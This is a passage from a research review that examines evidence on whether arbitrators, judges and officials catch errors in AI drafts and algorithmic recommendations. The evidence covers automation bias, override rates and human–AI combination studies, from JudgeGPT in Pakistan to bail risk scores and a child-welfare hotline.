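Selective reliance would lead an arbitrator to miss errors that favour the side they already prefer. An arbitrator who finds the roofing contractor more sympathetic might accept the draft's finding of thirty days of delay without opening an exhibit, but check every citation if the draft had found no delay. Forming a view before reading the draft protects against anchoring but could make this problem worse.

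Doctors have also missed much of the benefit of a good language model. Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, gave some doctors access to a model and planted no errors. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* reports that, among the 50 doctors, the median score was 76% for those with the model and 74% for those without it, a difference that was not statistically significant. The model alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the doctors without it.

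A trial with real patients also found no sign that doctors copied the AI. In *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, the researchers tried to tell from doctors' notes which doctors had received a chatbot's assessment beforehand, and did little better than guessing. They regard this as compelling evidence that doctors did not simply adopt the chatbot's content. The result is reassuring about ordinary use, but the notes would also look alike if the chatbot mostly reached the conclusions the doctors would have reached on their own. Because the trial included no planted errors, it does not show what the doctors would have done with a bad assessment.

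Experiments may disagree partly because their participants differed. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found evidence of automation bias in nine of the studies it collected and no evidence of it in four. Many of the nine used online workers who had no stake in the task and wanted to finish quickly. The studies of experts doing tasks from their own work found much weaker bias or none. This is encouraging for arbitrators, who know their subject. But the survey covers few studies, and the radiologists who followed wrong BI-RADS suggestions were also experts doing a task from their own work.

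### Whether reviewer and machine together beat either alone

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Every experiment reported how well humans did alone, the AI did alone, and the two did together. In more than 95% of the combinations, a human made the final decision after seeing the AI's input, as an arbitrator does with an AI draft.

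The experiments measured different things, such as accuracy, error and quality. To compare them, the team used Hedges' *g*, which is roughly the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation. A *g* of 0.5 means the combination did better by half a standard deviation, and a negative *g* means it did worse.

| Comparison | *g* | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Combination against humans alone | 0.64 | 0.53 to 0.74 |
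| Combination against the better of the two | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
| The same, where humans alone beat the AI | 0.46 | 0.28 to 0.66 |
| The same, where the AI alone beat humans | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |
| The same, for tasks of choosing between options | −0.27 | −0.44 to −0.10 |
| The same, for tasks of creating content | 0.19 | −0.09 to 0.48 |

On average, then, people did better with AI than without it, but worse than either the person or the AI alone, whichever was better. The first result supports giving arbitrators AI tools. The second matters more for human oversight, which is meant to improve on what the AI would have done alone. When the AI alone did better than people alone, adding a human made the results worse.

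The paper gives an example of two tasks with the same design, in both of which the AI alone was 73% accurate. In the first, people tried to spot fake hotel reviews. They were 55% accurate alone and 69% with the AI, so involving them raised the error rate from the AI's 27% to 31%. In the second, people classified pictures of birds. They were 81% accurate alone and 90% with the AI, so involving them cut the error rate from 27% to 10%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at knowing when to trust the AI.

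Whether human review improves a draft award could differ from one paragraph to the next. An experienced construction arbitrator may be far better than the software at judging whether a site diary is credible, while the software may be better at finding every email that mentions the roof. The same arbitrator could therefore improve the draft's assessment of the evidence and make its chronology less accurate.

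The positive figure for creating content offers little reassurance about awards, even though an award is a long piece of writing. Only 34 of the 370 results came from such tasks, and the gain was not statistically significant. An arbitrator writing an award also has to choose between options, such as which party wins the waiver point, and combinations of humans and AI did worst on tasks of that kind.

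The results varied widely, and almost all of the variation (97.7%) reflected real differences between experiments rather than chance, so the average of −0.23 does not predict the result for any particular tool. The explanations and confidence scores that many designers add to AI advice made no significant difference to the results. Neither did the type of participant, which is another reason not to assume that professional status protects a reviewer.

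A later paper, *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, reanalysed all 74 papers behind the meta-analysis and found that most gave participants little chance to learn. Human–AI combinations did somewhat better in studies that told participants how their decisions turned out. Explanations were associated with the combination outperforming the better of the human or the AI alone when participants also received this feedback, and with it underperforming when they didn't. The studies also differed in other ways, and the paper recommends experiments that vary feedback directly.

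### What carries over to arbitrators

Arbitrators get little of this feedback. If an arbitrator accepts thirty days of delay when the right answer was twelve, no court will normally point out the error. The reasons in an AI draft are also a form of explanation, so an arbitrator could review drafts for years with plenty of explanations but no feedback on outcomes, the combination associated with losses in the reanalysis.

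Arbitrators should benefit from having more time than the doctors in Pakistan, who had about twelve minutes per case. Even a small arbitration should allow hours, although the advantage shrinks when the institution sets a short deadline and a low fee. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, experts under time pressure switched from a right answer to a wrong one no more often than the others did, but their estimates were further off, so more time may help mainly by making estimates more accurate.

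The written record is a bigger advantage, since a radiologist who doubts a BI-RADS suggestion can only look at the image again. The imaging studies are therefore a poor guide to errors that an arbitrator can catch by checking a document, and a better guide to how arbitrators weigh evidence. But the record helps only if the arbitrator checks it. The Pakistani doctors also had other sources to consult, and flawed advice still lowered their scores.

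None of the experiments included two opposing parties, each with a reason to point out mistakes that hurt them. If the subcontractor argues waiver and the draft never answers the argument, the arbitrator can notice the omission by comparing the draft with the submission. Radiologists get no such prompt. This may be the strongest reason to expect arbitrators to do better than the participants in these studies. Having opposing parties helps less when the respondent files nothing or the parties never see the draft.

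On the other hand, the experiments planted far more errors than a commercial tool is likely to make. The suggestions were wrong for 30% of the later mammograms, and the flawed ChatGPT recommendations appeared in half of the cases. Since rare errors are easier to miss, an arbitrator with a good drafting tool might catch a smaller share of its errors than these participants caught.

The duty to give reasons should make arbitrators more careful, but the closest evidence is mixed. In *Automation Bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues tested professional pilots in simulated flights. Making pilots accountable for their performance had no significant effect. Pilots who said they felt accountable checked the automation more often and made fewer errors, but they may already have been more careful people. Pilots also tended to remember seeing confirming signals that had never appeared. An arbitrator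 could misremember a document in the same way and sincerely write that the file supports a finding when it does not. Writing the reasons from scratch would probably expose the mistake, because the arbitrator would have to find the exhibit to cite it. An AI draft supplies the reason and the citation, so the arbitrator can satisfy the duty without looking for the document.

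## Experiments on judges, arbitrators and legal tasks

Researchers have tested whether arbitrators make the same reasoning errors as other people. None of those experiments involved AI, but they looked for errors that a draft award could easily cause.

Helm, Wistrich and Rachlinski (2016) tested elite commercial arbitrators for the conjunction fallacy (judging a detailed story more likely than one of its parts), the framing effect (deciding differently when the same choice is presented as a gain instead of a loss) and confirmation bias (looking mainly for evidence that supports what one already believes). The arbitrators showed all three and performed "about the same as judges", according to the Indisputably blog post *Article Asks Whether Arbitrators are Human*.

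In the roofing dispute, a draft might include the claim that the contractor never approved the extra work because it had run out of money for extras. This cannot be more probable than the claim that the contractor never approved the work, but the motive makes it more convincing, and language models easily produce such connecting details. The draft could also describe the $18,000 for delay as money taken from the subcontractor or as compensation owed to the contractor. An arbitrator who has already read that no written approval exists may search the emails for confirmation and overlook the one message that disproves the claim.

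US magistrate judge Maritza Dominguez Braswell writes in *Invisible Judgments* (2026) that an AI system chooses the chronology, framing and order of research in seconds and presents only a polished answer. She considers biases hidden in these choices far more dangerous than hallucinations.

Franck, van Aaken and colleagues (2017), in *Inside the Arbitrator's Mind*, gave hypothetical cases to arbitrators at a congress of the International Council for Commercial Arbitration in Miami. The arbitrators often decided by intuition rather than full deliberation. They were prone to anchoring, framing, representativeness (judging how likely something is by how typical it looks) and egocentrism (overrating oneself). Representativeness could lead an arbitrator to accept an invented precedent because it looks typical. Egocentrism could undermine Article 14 of the AI Act, which is meant to keep reviewers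 aware of automation bias, because an arbitrator may accept that the bias exists and still believe that it affects only other people.

Some of the Miami results were favourable to arbitrators. They cast doubt on the common belief that arbitrators simply split the difference between the parties, and the arbitrators did at least as well as national judges had in earlier research. Experiments on judges are therefore a reasonable substitute where nobody has tested arbitrators.

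Experiments on judges suggest how strong an anchor can be. *The Anchoring Bias and its Effect on Judges*, a secondary account by The Law Project, covers studies of 1,090 judges in four countries. In one, a motion claiming that the case was worth less than $75,000 reduced the compensation by about 29%. In others, an absurd demand from a prosecutor lengthened prison sentences by between 28% and 60%. A 29% reduction in the $26,000 claim for extra work would be about $7,500. The comparison is rough because a figure in a draft award is usually less extreme than these anchors, which should weaken its effect, but also comes with reasons, which should strengthen it.

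### The missing experiment

No published experiment appears to have given arbitrators or judges AI drafts with known errors and counted how many they caught. The rate at which arbitrators detect such errors is therefore unknown, which is the central gap in the evidence. *Can Legal AI Know When It Is Wrong?* (2026), a related study, surveyed law students in India and left practising advocates and judges to future work.

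The experiment would be fairly simple to design. An institution could give one group of arbitrators the roofing file with a draft that wrongly finds thirty days of delay, give another group only the file, and compare the awards. Franck's team has already shown that arbitrators will take part in research at a conference.

The closest test so far used 66 law students. Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*, worked with the Superior Court of Los Angeles County, where companies that buy unpaid debts sue the debtors. Defendants respond in only 6% of debt collection cases. In the rest, the court decides from the company's papers alone whether the company is entitled to judgment. An arbitrator has much the same job when a respondent files nothing.

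The team built a tool that reads the file and recommends "satisfied" or "not satisfied" for each legal requirement, with links to highlighted passages in the documents. After 80 minutes of training, students reviewed files of about 55 pages, with at most ten minutes for each. Some students, chosen at random, had the tool. The errors were the tool's own, not planted by the researchers, so there is no doubt about whether they were realistic. Trained research assistants had established the right answers by majority vote. The table shows how often each decision was right.

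| Requirement | Students alone | Tool alone | Students with the tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date of last payment, and claim within the time limit | 78% | 87% | 88% |
| Balance when the lender wrote off the debt | 86% | 94% | 95% |
| Debtor's address | 85% | 89% | 92% |
| Chain of ownership of the debt | 88% | 92% | 93% |
| Debtor's agreement to the debt | 95% | 96% | 98% |
| Sworn declaration | 97% | 98% | 99% |
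| Amount requested matches the complaint | 90% | 93% | 91% |
| Simple average | 88.4% | 92.7% | 93.7% |

The students with the tool were more accurate and about 26% faster than those without it. They also did slightly better than the tool alone, although the difference was not statistically significant. They caught most of the tool's mistakes but accepted some wrong recommendations on points that unaided students got right.

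These figures also give a rough estimate of wrongful overrides. The tool was wrong in about 7.3% of decisions. If the students had caught only half of those errors, the ones they missed would have made 3.65% of their decisions wrong. Their actual error rate was 6.3%, so the remaining 2.65 percentage points must have come from correct recommendations that they rejected or failed to confirm in time. That is almost 3% of the correct recommendations, and the share must be higher if they caught more than half of the errors. Wrongful overrides therefore cancelled most of the benefit of catching the tool's errors.

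Students with the tool spotted 17 of 18 instances in which the company asked for more than its complaint allowed, compared with 11 of 18 for students without it. But both groups missed three of the six breaks in the chain of ownership, which takes more reasoning to check than a date. Six is a very small number, but the result fits the concern that a draft's reasoning is harder to check than its facts.

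An arbitrator would have more experience than these students and usually more time. But the students reviewed separate yes-or-no recommendations, each with its own evidence, and a forty-page award is much harder to divide into parts that can be checked separately. The highlighted sources may also have helped the students. In *Building a Better Lawyer*, Nielsen, Skylaki and colleagues (2025) gave 206 law students either AI summaries of legal complaints or AI highlighting inside them. According to Worledge and colleagues, highlighting cut time by 30% with no measured loss of quality, while summaries alone improved neither speed nor quality.

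Unaided humans also miss errors. Los Angeles court attorneys spend about four minutes on each of these files. The court had granted all 92 requests for judgment in a random sample, but Worledge and colleagues found six with defects that should have prevented judgment. A mediocre reviewer with a good tool could easily catch more of these defects.

### JudgeGPT in Pakistan

The largest experiment with real judges measured how much work they finished. For *Courts of Tomorrow* (2026), Mehmood, Goessmann and Ash built JudgeGPT, a chatbot for Pakistan's trial courts. It uses OpenAI's GPT-4 models and searches about 129,000 Pakistani judgments and statutes. Its footnotes, which judges can open, cite the passages it finds.

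The team randomly divided 1,559 judges from 118 districts into three groups. The first, with 1,197 judges, received JudgeGPT and training in how to use it. The second, with 180, received JudgeGPT and a general course on technology and law. The remaining 182 received only the general course.

Districts where more judges had both the tool and the training resolved more cases. In a district with the median share of such judges, about 20%, the estimated increase was 1,848 cases a year, or 6.3% of the average district's total.

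Pakistan publishes case statistics by district and not by judge, so the team could not compare the three groups directly. Instead, this estimate comes from comparing changes across districts with different shares of judges assigned to the first wave of training, in March 2024. The statistics end in December 2024, before the other two groups began their courses. A district's share may depend on how many of its judges volunteered as well as on the lottery, although the team found that districts with high and low shares had looked similar before the training.

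The effect is surprisingly large. If 20% of the judges produced all of a 6.3% increase, and they had ordinary caseloads, they resolved over 30% more cases on average. Yet these judges opened JudgeGPT an average of fewer than 60 times in the first 40 weeks. The tool may have saved a lot of time with each use, but the estimate needs to be confirmed with data from later years.

The quality measures showed no sign of harm. The same rise in exposure was associated with about 0.15 fewer appeals per 1,000 resolved cases, a change of less than 1% that was not statistically significant after the strictest corrections for testing many outcomes. In about 4,000 opinions that the judges submitted from before and after the training, length, readability and the number of legal arguments barely changed. A GPT model compared earlier and later opinions by the same judge and rated the later one higher about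 59% of the time in the group with targeted training, against 42% in the group without JudgeGPT. Two Pakistani lawyers, taken together, agreed with the model in 70.6% of the comparisons they checked, nearly as often as they agreed with each other.

Nobody can calculate what share of JudgeGPT's wrong answers the judges rejected, because nobody recorded which answers were wrong. A flat appeal rate could mean that the chatbot made many mistakes and the judges caught them all, or equally that it made few and the judges checked nothing.

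Appeals are also a weak measure of error because a litigant has to notice a mistake, care about it and be able to pay for a challenge. Some litigants may accept a loss caused by a misread document, and others may appeal a correct decision. The statistics cover appeals heard by other judges in the same courts, and it could take years for enough decisions to reach the higher courts to show how often those courts reverse them. Arbitration usually has no appeals, so even this limited evidence is unavailable.

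A text score has a different weakness, because the evaluator compares pieces of writing without checking them against the case file. An award that overlooks an exhibit can still present its facts clearly, reason well from them and be well written. The lawyers' agreement with the model shows that both recognise a better-written opinion, but not that such an opinion gets the facts right. The judges also chose which opinions to submit.

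The chat logs give a better idea of what there was to check. Almost 60% of prompts asked for information about law or procedure. In about a fifth, the judge had already reached a conclusion and wanted help expressing it. In another fifth, the judge asked the chatbot to assess the right decision, supply the reasoning or write an opinion without much guidance. Those last prompts most resemble AI-led arbitration. A version of the experiment that checked the answers against the files would reveal much more about oversight than the number of cases resolved.

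### A pretrial risk score in Wisconsin

Another trial with real judges did try to measure wrong decisions. In Dane County, Wisconsin, judges decide whether to release an arrested person on a signed promise to return or to require cash bail. They may receive the Public Safety Assessment, a score that uses the person's age and criminal history to estimate the risk of releasing them. Imai and colleagues reported the trial in 2023, and Ben-Michael and colleagues analysed it further in 2025. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on AI and judicial decisions, describes the trial as the first randomised field trial of its kind.

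The researchers calculated the score in every case but showed it to the judge in only a random subset. Comparing the two sets of cases gives the effect of seeing the score. A decision counts as wrong if the judge requires cash from someone who would not have reoffended, or releases someone who then reoffends.

Assessing the score without a judge is harder, because the score never decided a case by itself. Suppose the judge released a person for whom the score recommended cash bail. The researchers can see whether that person reoffended, so they can tell whether the score was too harsh. But if the judge required cash bail and the score recommended release, nobody knows whether the person would have reoffended after an unconditional release, so the researchers have to allow for both possibilities.

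The trial covered 1,891 cases. Judges who saw the score followed its recommendation 70% of the time, but they did not make significantly more or fewer wrong decisions than judges who did not see it. The score alone did worse than the judges alone, mainly because it recommended cash bail unnecessarily.

This result is moderately encouraging for human oversight. The judges kept the score's excessive harshness out of their decisions, as reviewers should when a tool is worse than they are. But they would have done just as well without the score. The trial also cannot show what happens when the tool is better than the reviewer. In experiments outside law, human involvement often made results worse in that situation.

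Judges might have agreed with the score in 60% or 65% of cases without seeing it, because many bail decisions are obvious, so the 70% agreement rate does not measure how much they trusted it. The absence of an average effect also does not show that the judges handled each recommendation well. They could have used the score to correct some of their own mistakes and made an equal number of new ones by following it.

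*Man and machine* concludes that research on risk scores, including non-randomised studies, gives no evidence of over-reliance. That seems right for risk scores, but arbitrators have more reason to rely on a draft award, because an arbitrator who ignores the draft has to write the whole award, while a judge who ignores a score still writes the same short order. In a laboratory experiment by Ben Green and Yiling Chen, described in the same review, people with an algorithm's advice predicted reoffending better than people without it but significantly worse than the algorithm. Human review can therefore also fail because people rely too little on the algorithm.

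### The errors a reviewer would meet

How often an arbitrator would see an error depends on the tool and the question. The Los Angeles tool's error rate was about 2% for sworn declarations and 13% for payment dates. Its error rates across the seven requirements add up to about one wrong recommendation for every two files, so a reviewer would see mistakes regularly even though more than nine in ten recommendations were correct. The tool ran on GPT-4.1, an old model, and newer models probably make fewer such mistakes.

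*Can Legal AI Know When It Is Wrong?* tested language models on Indian law and found that they did well on established contract principles and older cases. They did worse on recent changes to statutes, such as the 2018 amendments to the Specific Relief Act, where the rate of confident but wrong answers peaked at 31.7%. If the governing law in the roofing dispute had recently changed its test for waiver, a model might confidently apply the old test. An experienced arbitrator who had learned the old test might agree with it.

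A quick check also misses some errors. In *How Can AI Augment Access to Justice?* (2025), a study based on interviews with US public defenders, one lawyer said AI tools from the legal publishers Westlaw and LexisNexis often cited real cases for principles those cases do not support. A reviewer can confirm that a case exists in a few seconds, but may need half an hour to read the decision and find such an error.

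*From Process to Evidence* (2026) argues that reviewing a draft cannot, even in principle, reveal what the draft omits, because the reviewer would have to redo the work to find out. A New York judge, for example, complained that AI-generated court filings ignored controlling appellate decisions. The argument is strongest when neither party cited the missing authority, because comparing the draft with their submissions would not reveal the omission.

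An AI system might also write a different draft if run again on the same case. Suttle (2026), in *Judge Dread?*, describes a study by Blair-Stanek and Van Durme in which models given the same facts and law often reached different conclusions on hard legal questions. An arbitrator who sees one confidently worded draft cannot tell that a second run might have favoured the other side.

Posner and Saran tested how GPT-4o applied precedent and whether legally irrelevant facts swayed it. According to Suttle, they concluded that GPT-4o applied precedent correctly and that sympathy for the defendant influenced GPT-4o less than it influenced real judges. Current models probably follow precedent better than GPT-4o did.

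If that finding holds for arbitration, some overrides would make awards worse. Suppose the contract plainly requires written approval, the law allows no exception, and the draft rejects the claim for extra work. An arbitrator who feels sorry for a small subcontractor might allow the claim anyway. But applying precedent strictly isn't always better. Where the law of waiver leaves room for judgment, an arbitrator who notices that the contractor encouraged the extra work may correct a draft that followed the contract's wording too rigidly. The comparison between GPT-4o and judges doesn't show which kind of override would be more common.

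Models do less well at resisting good advocacy. Suttle and his colleague David Lillis took real appeals on which the judges had disagreed and had four language models of varying quality write arguments for each side. They then asked other models to decide, repeating the procedure 24,000 times. Although they assigned the advocates to sides at random, the stronger advocate in a pairing typically won between 58% and 71% of the time. When the strongest faced the weakest, it won between 63% and more than 90% of the time, depending on which model judged.

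This matters in arbitration because many smaller parties have no lawyer. A subcontractor who writes their own submission could lose a close point to a contractor with a well-drafted brief, and the AI's draft would then contain no false statement for the arbitrator to find. The arbitrator may not be a good safeguard, since the same brief could persuade them too. As Suttle acknowledges, nobody knows whether models are more or less persuadable than human judges, and finding out would require experiments on judges.

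### How fair people find a reviewed decision

A human reviewer can make a decision more acceptable without making it more accurate. Chen, Hermstrüwer and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating the judicial human–AI fairness gap*, started from the finding that people regard mach
decisions as less fair than those of human judges. In two experiments, they asked 7,651 participants to evaluate sentencing, bail and arbitration decisions made by a human, by an algorithm, or by a human who considered an algorithm's recommendation and made the final decision.

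Giving a human the final say eliminated the difference in perceived fairness, even when that person hardly examined the recommendation. The difference disappeared among White and conservative participants but only narrowed among Black liberals.

These ratings don't measure how many errors a reviewer finds. One arbitrator might spend ten hours comparing a draft with the file, and another might skim it for ten minutes. If people respond to real institutions as they did in the experiments, they will consider the two procedures about equally fair, although the first arbitrator will probably catch far more mistakes. Chen and colleagues use the term "human-washing" for the danger that nominal oversight can make a flawed algorithmic process look legitimate.

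Their result supports Green's argument that oversight rules can make bad systems respectable. It also means institutions are under less commercial pressure to review carefully, because they can get most of the gain in perceived fairness from a reviewer who does very little. Companies with large sums at stake may be more demanding than members of the public in an experiment. But they usually cannot see how long an arbitrator spent on a draft, and they cannot choose the institution that catches more errors if none publishes its detection rate.

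## Records of deployed systems: how often officials override and whether they are right

Records of deployed systems cover real decisions, but unlike experiments, they seldom identify which outputs were wrong. They show that an official departed from a recommendation and sometimes what happened afterwards, and researchers have to infer from that whether the departure was an improvement. Most of the good studies are about judges who see a risk score, which contains much less than a draft award.

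### Sentencing in Virginia

In July 2002 Virginia's courts began scoring people convicted of drug, larceny or fraud offences who had no violent record. A probation officer or prosecutor adds up points for things like age, employment and earlier convictions. If the total falls below a cutoff, originally set to pick out the lowest-risk quarter, the form recommends "diversion", meaning probation or a shorter time in jail. The judge can ignore the recommendation.

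*Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (Stevenson and Doleac, 2019) reports that judges followed the form's recommendation to divert a defendant in only 44% of cases, an override rate of 56%. Judges also diverted about 16% of the defendants for whom the form made no recommendation.

If the judges were correcting the score's mistakes about risk, their overrides should match a second estimate of risk that uses more information. Stevenson and Doleac built such an estimate from the defendants' criminal histories and found no match. Age predicted the overrides much better. Defendants under 23 were six to seven percentage points more likely to be diverted than older ones with the same score and guideline sentence, although young people reoffend more. Judges have long treated youth as a reason for leniency, and they continued to do so when they had the score.

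This makes it hard to call the overrides right or wrong. Introducing the score led to no robust fall in reoffending. In the published version of the study, Stevenson and Doleac (2024) simulated judges always following the recommendations and found that fewer people would have gone to jail but young defendants would have received longer sentences. Someone who thinks teenagers are less to blame for their actions will prefer the judges' actual decisions. An arbitrator can less easily defend an override this way, because the parties' contract and the governing law determine what the award should achieve.

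The override rate also counts decisions as the judge's even when other people helped make them. Nearly nine in ten felony convictions in Virginia came from guilty pleas, and in many of those the prosecutor and the defence had already agreed on the sentence.

The results of a later study in the same state seem clearer. Tulane University's *AI sentencing cut jail time for low-risk offenders* summarises research by Yi-Jen Ho and colleagues on more than 50,000 convictions. When the tool recommended an alternative to jail, about 14% of offenders reoffended if the judge agreed, compared with 25.7% if the judge jailed them anyway. Ho concludes that following the recommendations reduces reoffending.

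The comparison alone does not establish that. The judges may have jailed people who looked more dangerous for reasons the score left out, such as threats made to a witness, in which case the higher figure would suggest that they chose well. Or jail itself may have made people more likely to reoffend, which would suggest the overrides were wrong. Both explanations fit the same two percentages. Stevenson and Doleac could test the second more reliably because they compared defendants just above and just below the cutoff, who are nearly identical apart from the recommendation. They found that incarceration reduced reoffending for up to seven years after sentencing, which makes the first explanation seem rather more likely than Ho's conclusion allows.

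### Estimating what a detained person would have done

Bail is easier to study than sentencing because the law gives the judge a single goal. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) covers 37,855 cases and 62 judges in a large mid-Atlantic city between October 2016 and March 2020. Judges there were supposed to release most defendants while limiting "misconduct", which means missing a court date or being arrested again before the case ended. The judge received a short report with two risk scores from 1 to 6 and a recommendation.

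The judges overrode the recommendation in 18% of cases. They detained 12% of the people the algorithm would have released, and released 54% of those it would have detained.

Comparing each judge with the algorithm working alone would show whether these overrides helped, but as in the Dane County trial, nobody knows what the detained defendants would have done if released. Looking only at released defendants does not solve the problem, because the judge chose them.

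Angelova and colleagues get around this by using the court's shift rota, which assigned judges more or less at random. Judges on similar shifts therefore saw similar defendants, and differences in their results come from their decisions. Suppose one judge releases 70% of defendants, and 12% of those released commit misconduct. A second releases 80%, with 13% misconduct, and a third releases 90%, with 14%. The three points lie on a line, and if the line continues, a judge who released everybody would see 15%. That is an estimate of how all the defendants would have behaved if released, including the ones who were jailed.

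The researchers use the same method to estimate how the algorithm would have done at the second judge's release rate. They take only the 80% of defendants with the lowest scores and draw the line again for that group. If the line reaches 11% at full release, the algorithm could have released as many people as the second judge with two percentage points less misconduct. The comparison holds the release rate fixed because otherwise a judge could look skilful merely by locking up more people.

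On this measure, about 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm. Misconduct was 2.4 percentage points higher on average than if the algorithm had decided alone at the same release rates. An estimated 69% did worse than they would have by picking people at random, though the margin of error is wide.

The totals show how the last result is possible. Among the people the judges released, 15.9% committed misconduct. If everyone had been released, an estimated 14.7% of all defendants would have done so. Since the judges released 83% of defendants, the rate among the people they detained would have been only about 9%. That number is very rough, because an error of one point in the 14.7% moves it by about six points, but it suggests that the judges, as a group, were not detaining the riskiest people.

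With no assumptions about the detained defendants, the records are compatible with anything from 0% to 98% of judges doing worse than the algorithm, so the narrower estimate depends on extending the line. For defendants with low scores, the line hardly has to be extended, because some judges released nearly all of them. A more cautious version, which stops at the most lenient judge and assumes the best or the worst about the remaining people, still puts at least 87% of judges below the algorithm. Counting only new arrests, or weighting offences by their cost to society, changes little.

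The other 10% of judges, who beat the algorithm, are the more interesting group for arbitration. They overrode it about as often as their colleagues did, and for similar-looking defendants. Their only distinguishing characteristic was that they were less likely to be former police officers. They did not differ in years of experience or in having a law degree. In a survey, the better judges said they gave more weight to mental health, substance abuse and financial resources, while the weaker ones said they gave more weight to demographic factors such as race. The differences in performance also lasted, as a judge's results in the first half of their cases predicted their results in the second half fairly well.

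This should trouble an arbitral institution that vouches for its AI-drafted awards by citing its arbitrators' experience. It would need to know which arbitrators improve the drafts, and it could not necessarily tell from their careers or their override rates. But the comparison with bail is limited, because simple formulas have long beaten people at predicting arrests, and a construction lawyer's knowledge of how extensions of time work has no real counterpart in a bail hearing. The result can also go the other way with a different score and different judges, as it did in the Dane County trial, where the judges alone did better than the score alone.

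Evidence from outside the courts is similarly divided. Angelova and colleagues cite Hoffman, Kahn and Li, who found that hiring managers who often overrode a test made worse hires. They also cite Finkelstein and colleagues, who found that doctors and their close relatives follow medication guidelines less than other patients do, perhaps because they know more.

### When following the recommendation is safer for the judge

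Officials may also follow a recommendation because it protects them. *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright) isolates the effect of recommendations by comparing Kentucky bail cases in which judges received one with cases in which they did not. In marginal cases, a lenient recommendation increased lenient bail decisions by 30–40%. McKay (2025), in *Who decides?*, notes that the algorithm's predictions had not changed, so judges learned nothing new about the defendant from the recommendation.

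Albright suggests that a recommendation reduces the blame judges face for mistakes. If a released defendant commits a crime, the judge can point out that the algorithm had advised release. Several Virginia judges gave Stevenson and Doleac the same explanation in interviews. Virginia's separate score for sex offenders could only justify longer sentences, yet after the state introduced it, people convicted of rape received sentences about 24% shorter on average. The judges' explanation would account for this drop, since a low score apparently gave them a way to defend lenient sentences.

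Public pressure can make officials override less often. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024), in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, found that just before a vote, judges facing re-election became much more likely to follow an algorithm's advice to detain high-risk defendants, and returned to normal afterwards. Defendants' misconduct hardly changed, so the extra compliance did not make the decisions more accurate.

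Arbitrators don't stand for election, but they do depend on being appointed again. An arbitrator who signs an AI draft that turns out to be wrong can blame the institution's own software, but one who rewrites the draft and turns out to be wrong has nobody else to blame. The Kentucky result also suggests that the proposed outcome, the final step of an AI-led workflow, may itself influence the decision. An arbitrator who has read the software's summary and its analysis of each issue may already know everything the proposal is based on, yet still decide differently after seeing the proposed winner.

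Judges also varied in how closely they followed the Kentucky recommendations, and Albright found that lenient recommendations widened the gap between Black and white defendants with identical risk scores. Ho's study similarly found that Virginia judges more often refused diversion to Black offenders whom the tool had recommended for it. A slant in arbitrators' overrides, like a slant in the drafts, would show up only across many awards.

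### Systems that officials almost never override

At the other extreme, officials nearly always follow the system. In 2014 Poland's employment offices began sorting unemployed people into three profiles, which determined what help they could get. A computer assigned the profile from the answers to an interview, and a clerk could change it. *Profiling the Unemployed in Poland* (2015), by Jędrzej Niklas, Karolina Sztandar-Sztanderska and Katarzyna Szymielewicz, reported that clerks changed the profile in 0.58% of cases. Prisons in Catalonia use a tool called RisCanvi to rate the risk that an inmate will be violent or reoffend, and the ratings feed into decisions about leave and parole. The newspaper La Vanguardia reported in 2021 that staff departed from its ratings in 3.2% of cases.

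These rates alone do not prove rubber-stamping, because the systems may nearly always be right. But a very low rate limits the share of errors that officials can have corrected. If an audit found that 10% of profiles had initially been wrong, clerks who changed 0.58% of profiles would have corrected fewer than 6% of the errors, even if every change was an improvement. At the same error rate, the Catalan staff would have corrected at most 32%.

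The audit is the difficult part. There may be no single correct profile for an unemployed person. With RisCanvi, one can check later whether a released prisoner reoffended, but a high-risk rating is not proved wrong when the person does not reoffend, because a high risk is not a certainty. A draft award is easier to audit, at least for errors that can be checked against a document. If the AAA-ICDR disclosed that its arbitrators change the outcome of 1% of drafts, and independent lawyers found a decisive factual error in 5% of a sample of the original drafts, then the arbitrators could be catching at most a fifth of those errors. Both figures are needed to reach that conclusion.

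Anyone measuring the override rate would also have to decide what counts as a change. An arbitrator who rewrites forty sentences of a draft but leaves the sum awarded the same has not overridden it.

### A hotline that showed the wrong scores

The best evidence that people can resist a faulty system comes from an accident in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. Staff on a child-welfare hotline there decide which calls about possible abuse or neglect should be investigated. In August 2016 the county gave them a tool that uses administrative records to predict, on a scale from 1 to 20, how likely the children are to be removed from home or reported again. If the predicted risk of removal was 18 or more, the screen marked the call as a "mandatory" investigation, and staff needed a supervisor's approval to drop it.

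It later turned out that some of the database queries behind the score had been wrongly returning zeros, so staff had been seeing scores that were too low or too high, usually by a little but sometimes by a lot. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) recalculates what each score should have been, using data the county had kept. It covers 11,802 calls from before and after the launch, excluding those that the law required staff to investigate.

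The staff did take the tool into account. After its introduction, they investigated about the same share of calls as before, roughly 45%, but they chose different ones. The investigation rate for calls that deserved the mandatory label rose from 58% to 71%.

| What the screen showed | What the score should have been | Share investigated |
|---|---|---|
| Mandatory investigation | All such calls, right or wrong | 66% |
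| Mandatory investigation | Below the mandatory level | 57% |
| 11 to 15 | Higher than shown | Almost 60% |
| 11 to 15 | The same or lower | About 30% |

In the two rows for displayed scores of 11 to 15, staff were about twice as likely to investigate when the score understated the risk, so they were not relying only on the number on the screen. Among calls that should have been marked as mandatory, staff investigated at about the same rate whatever the screen showed, even when the score was more than twelve points too low.

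The results of the investigations support their judgment. After a social worker visits a family, the agency can open a case and provide services. It did so for more than half of the investigated calls in the 11 to 15 range whose scores had been too low, compared with 15% of the other investigated calls in that range. This is better evidence than agreement with the corrected score, which is only a prediction. As usual, though, the evidence excludes dropped calls, because nobody visited those families.

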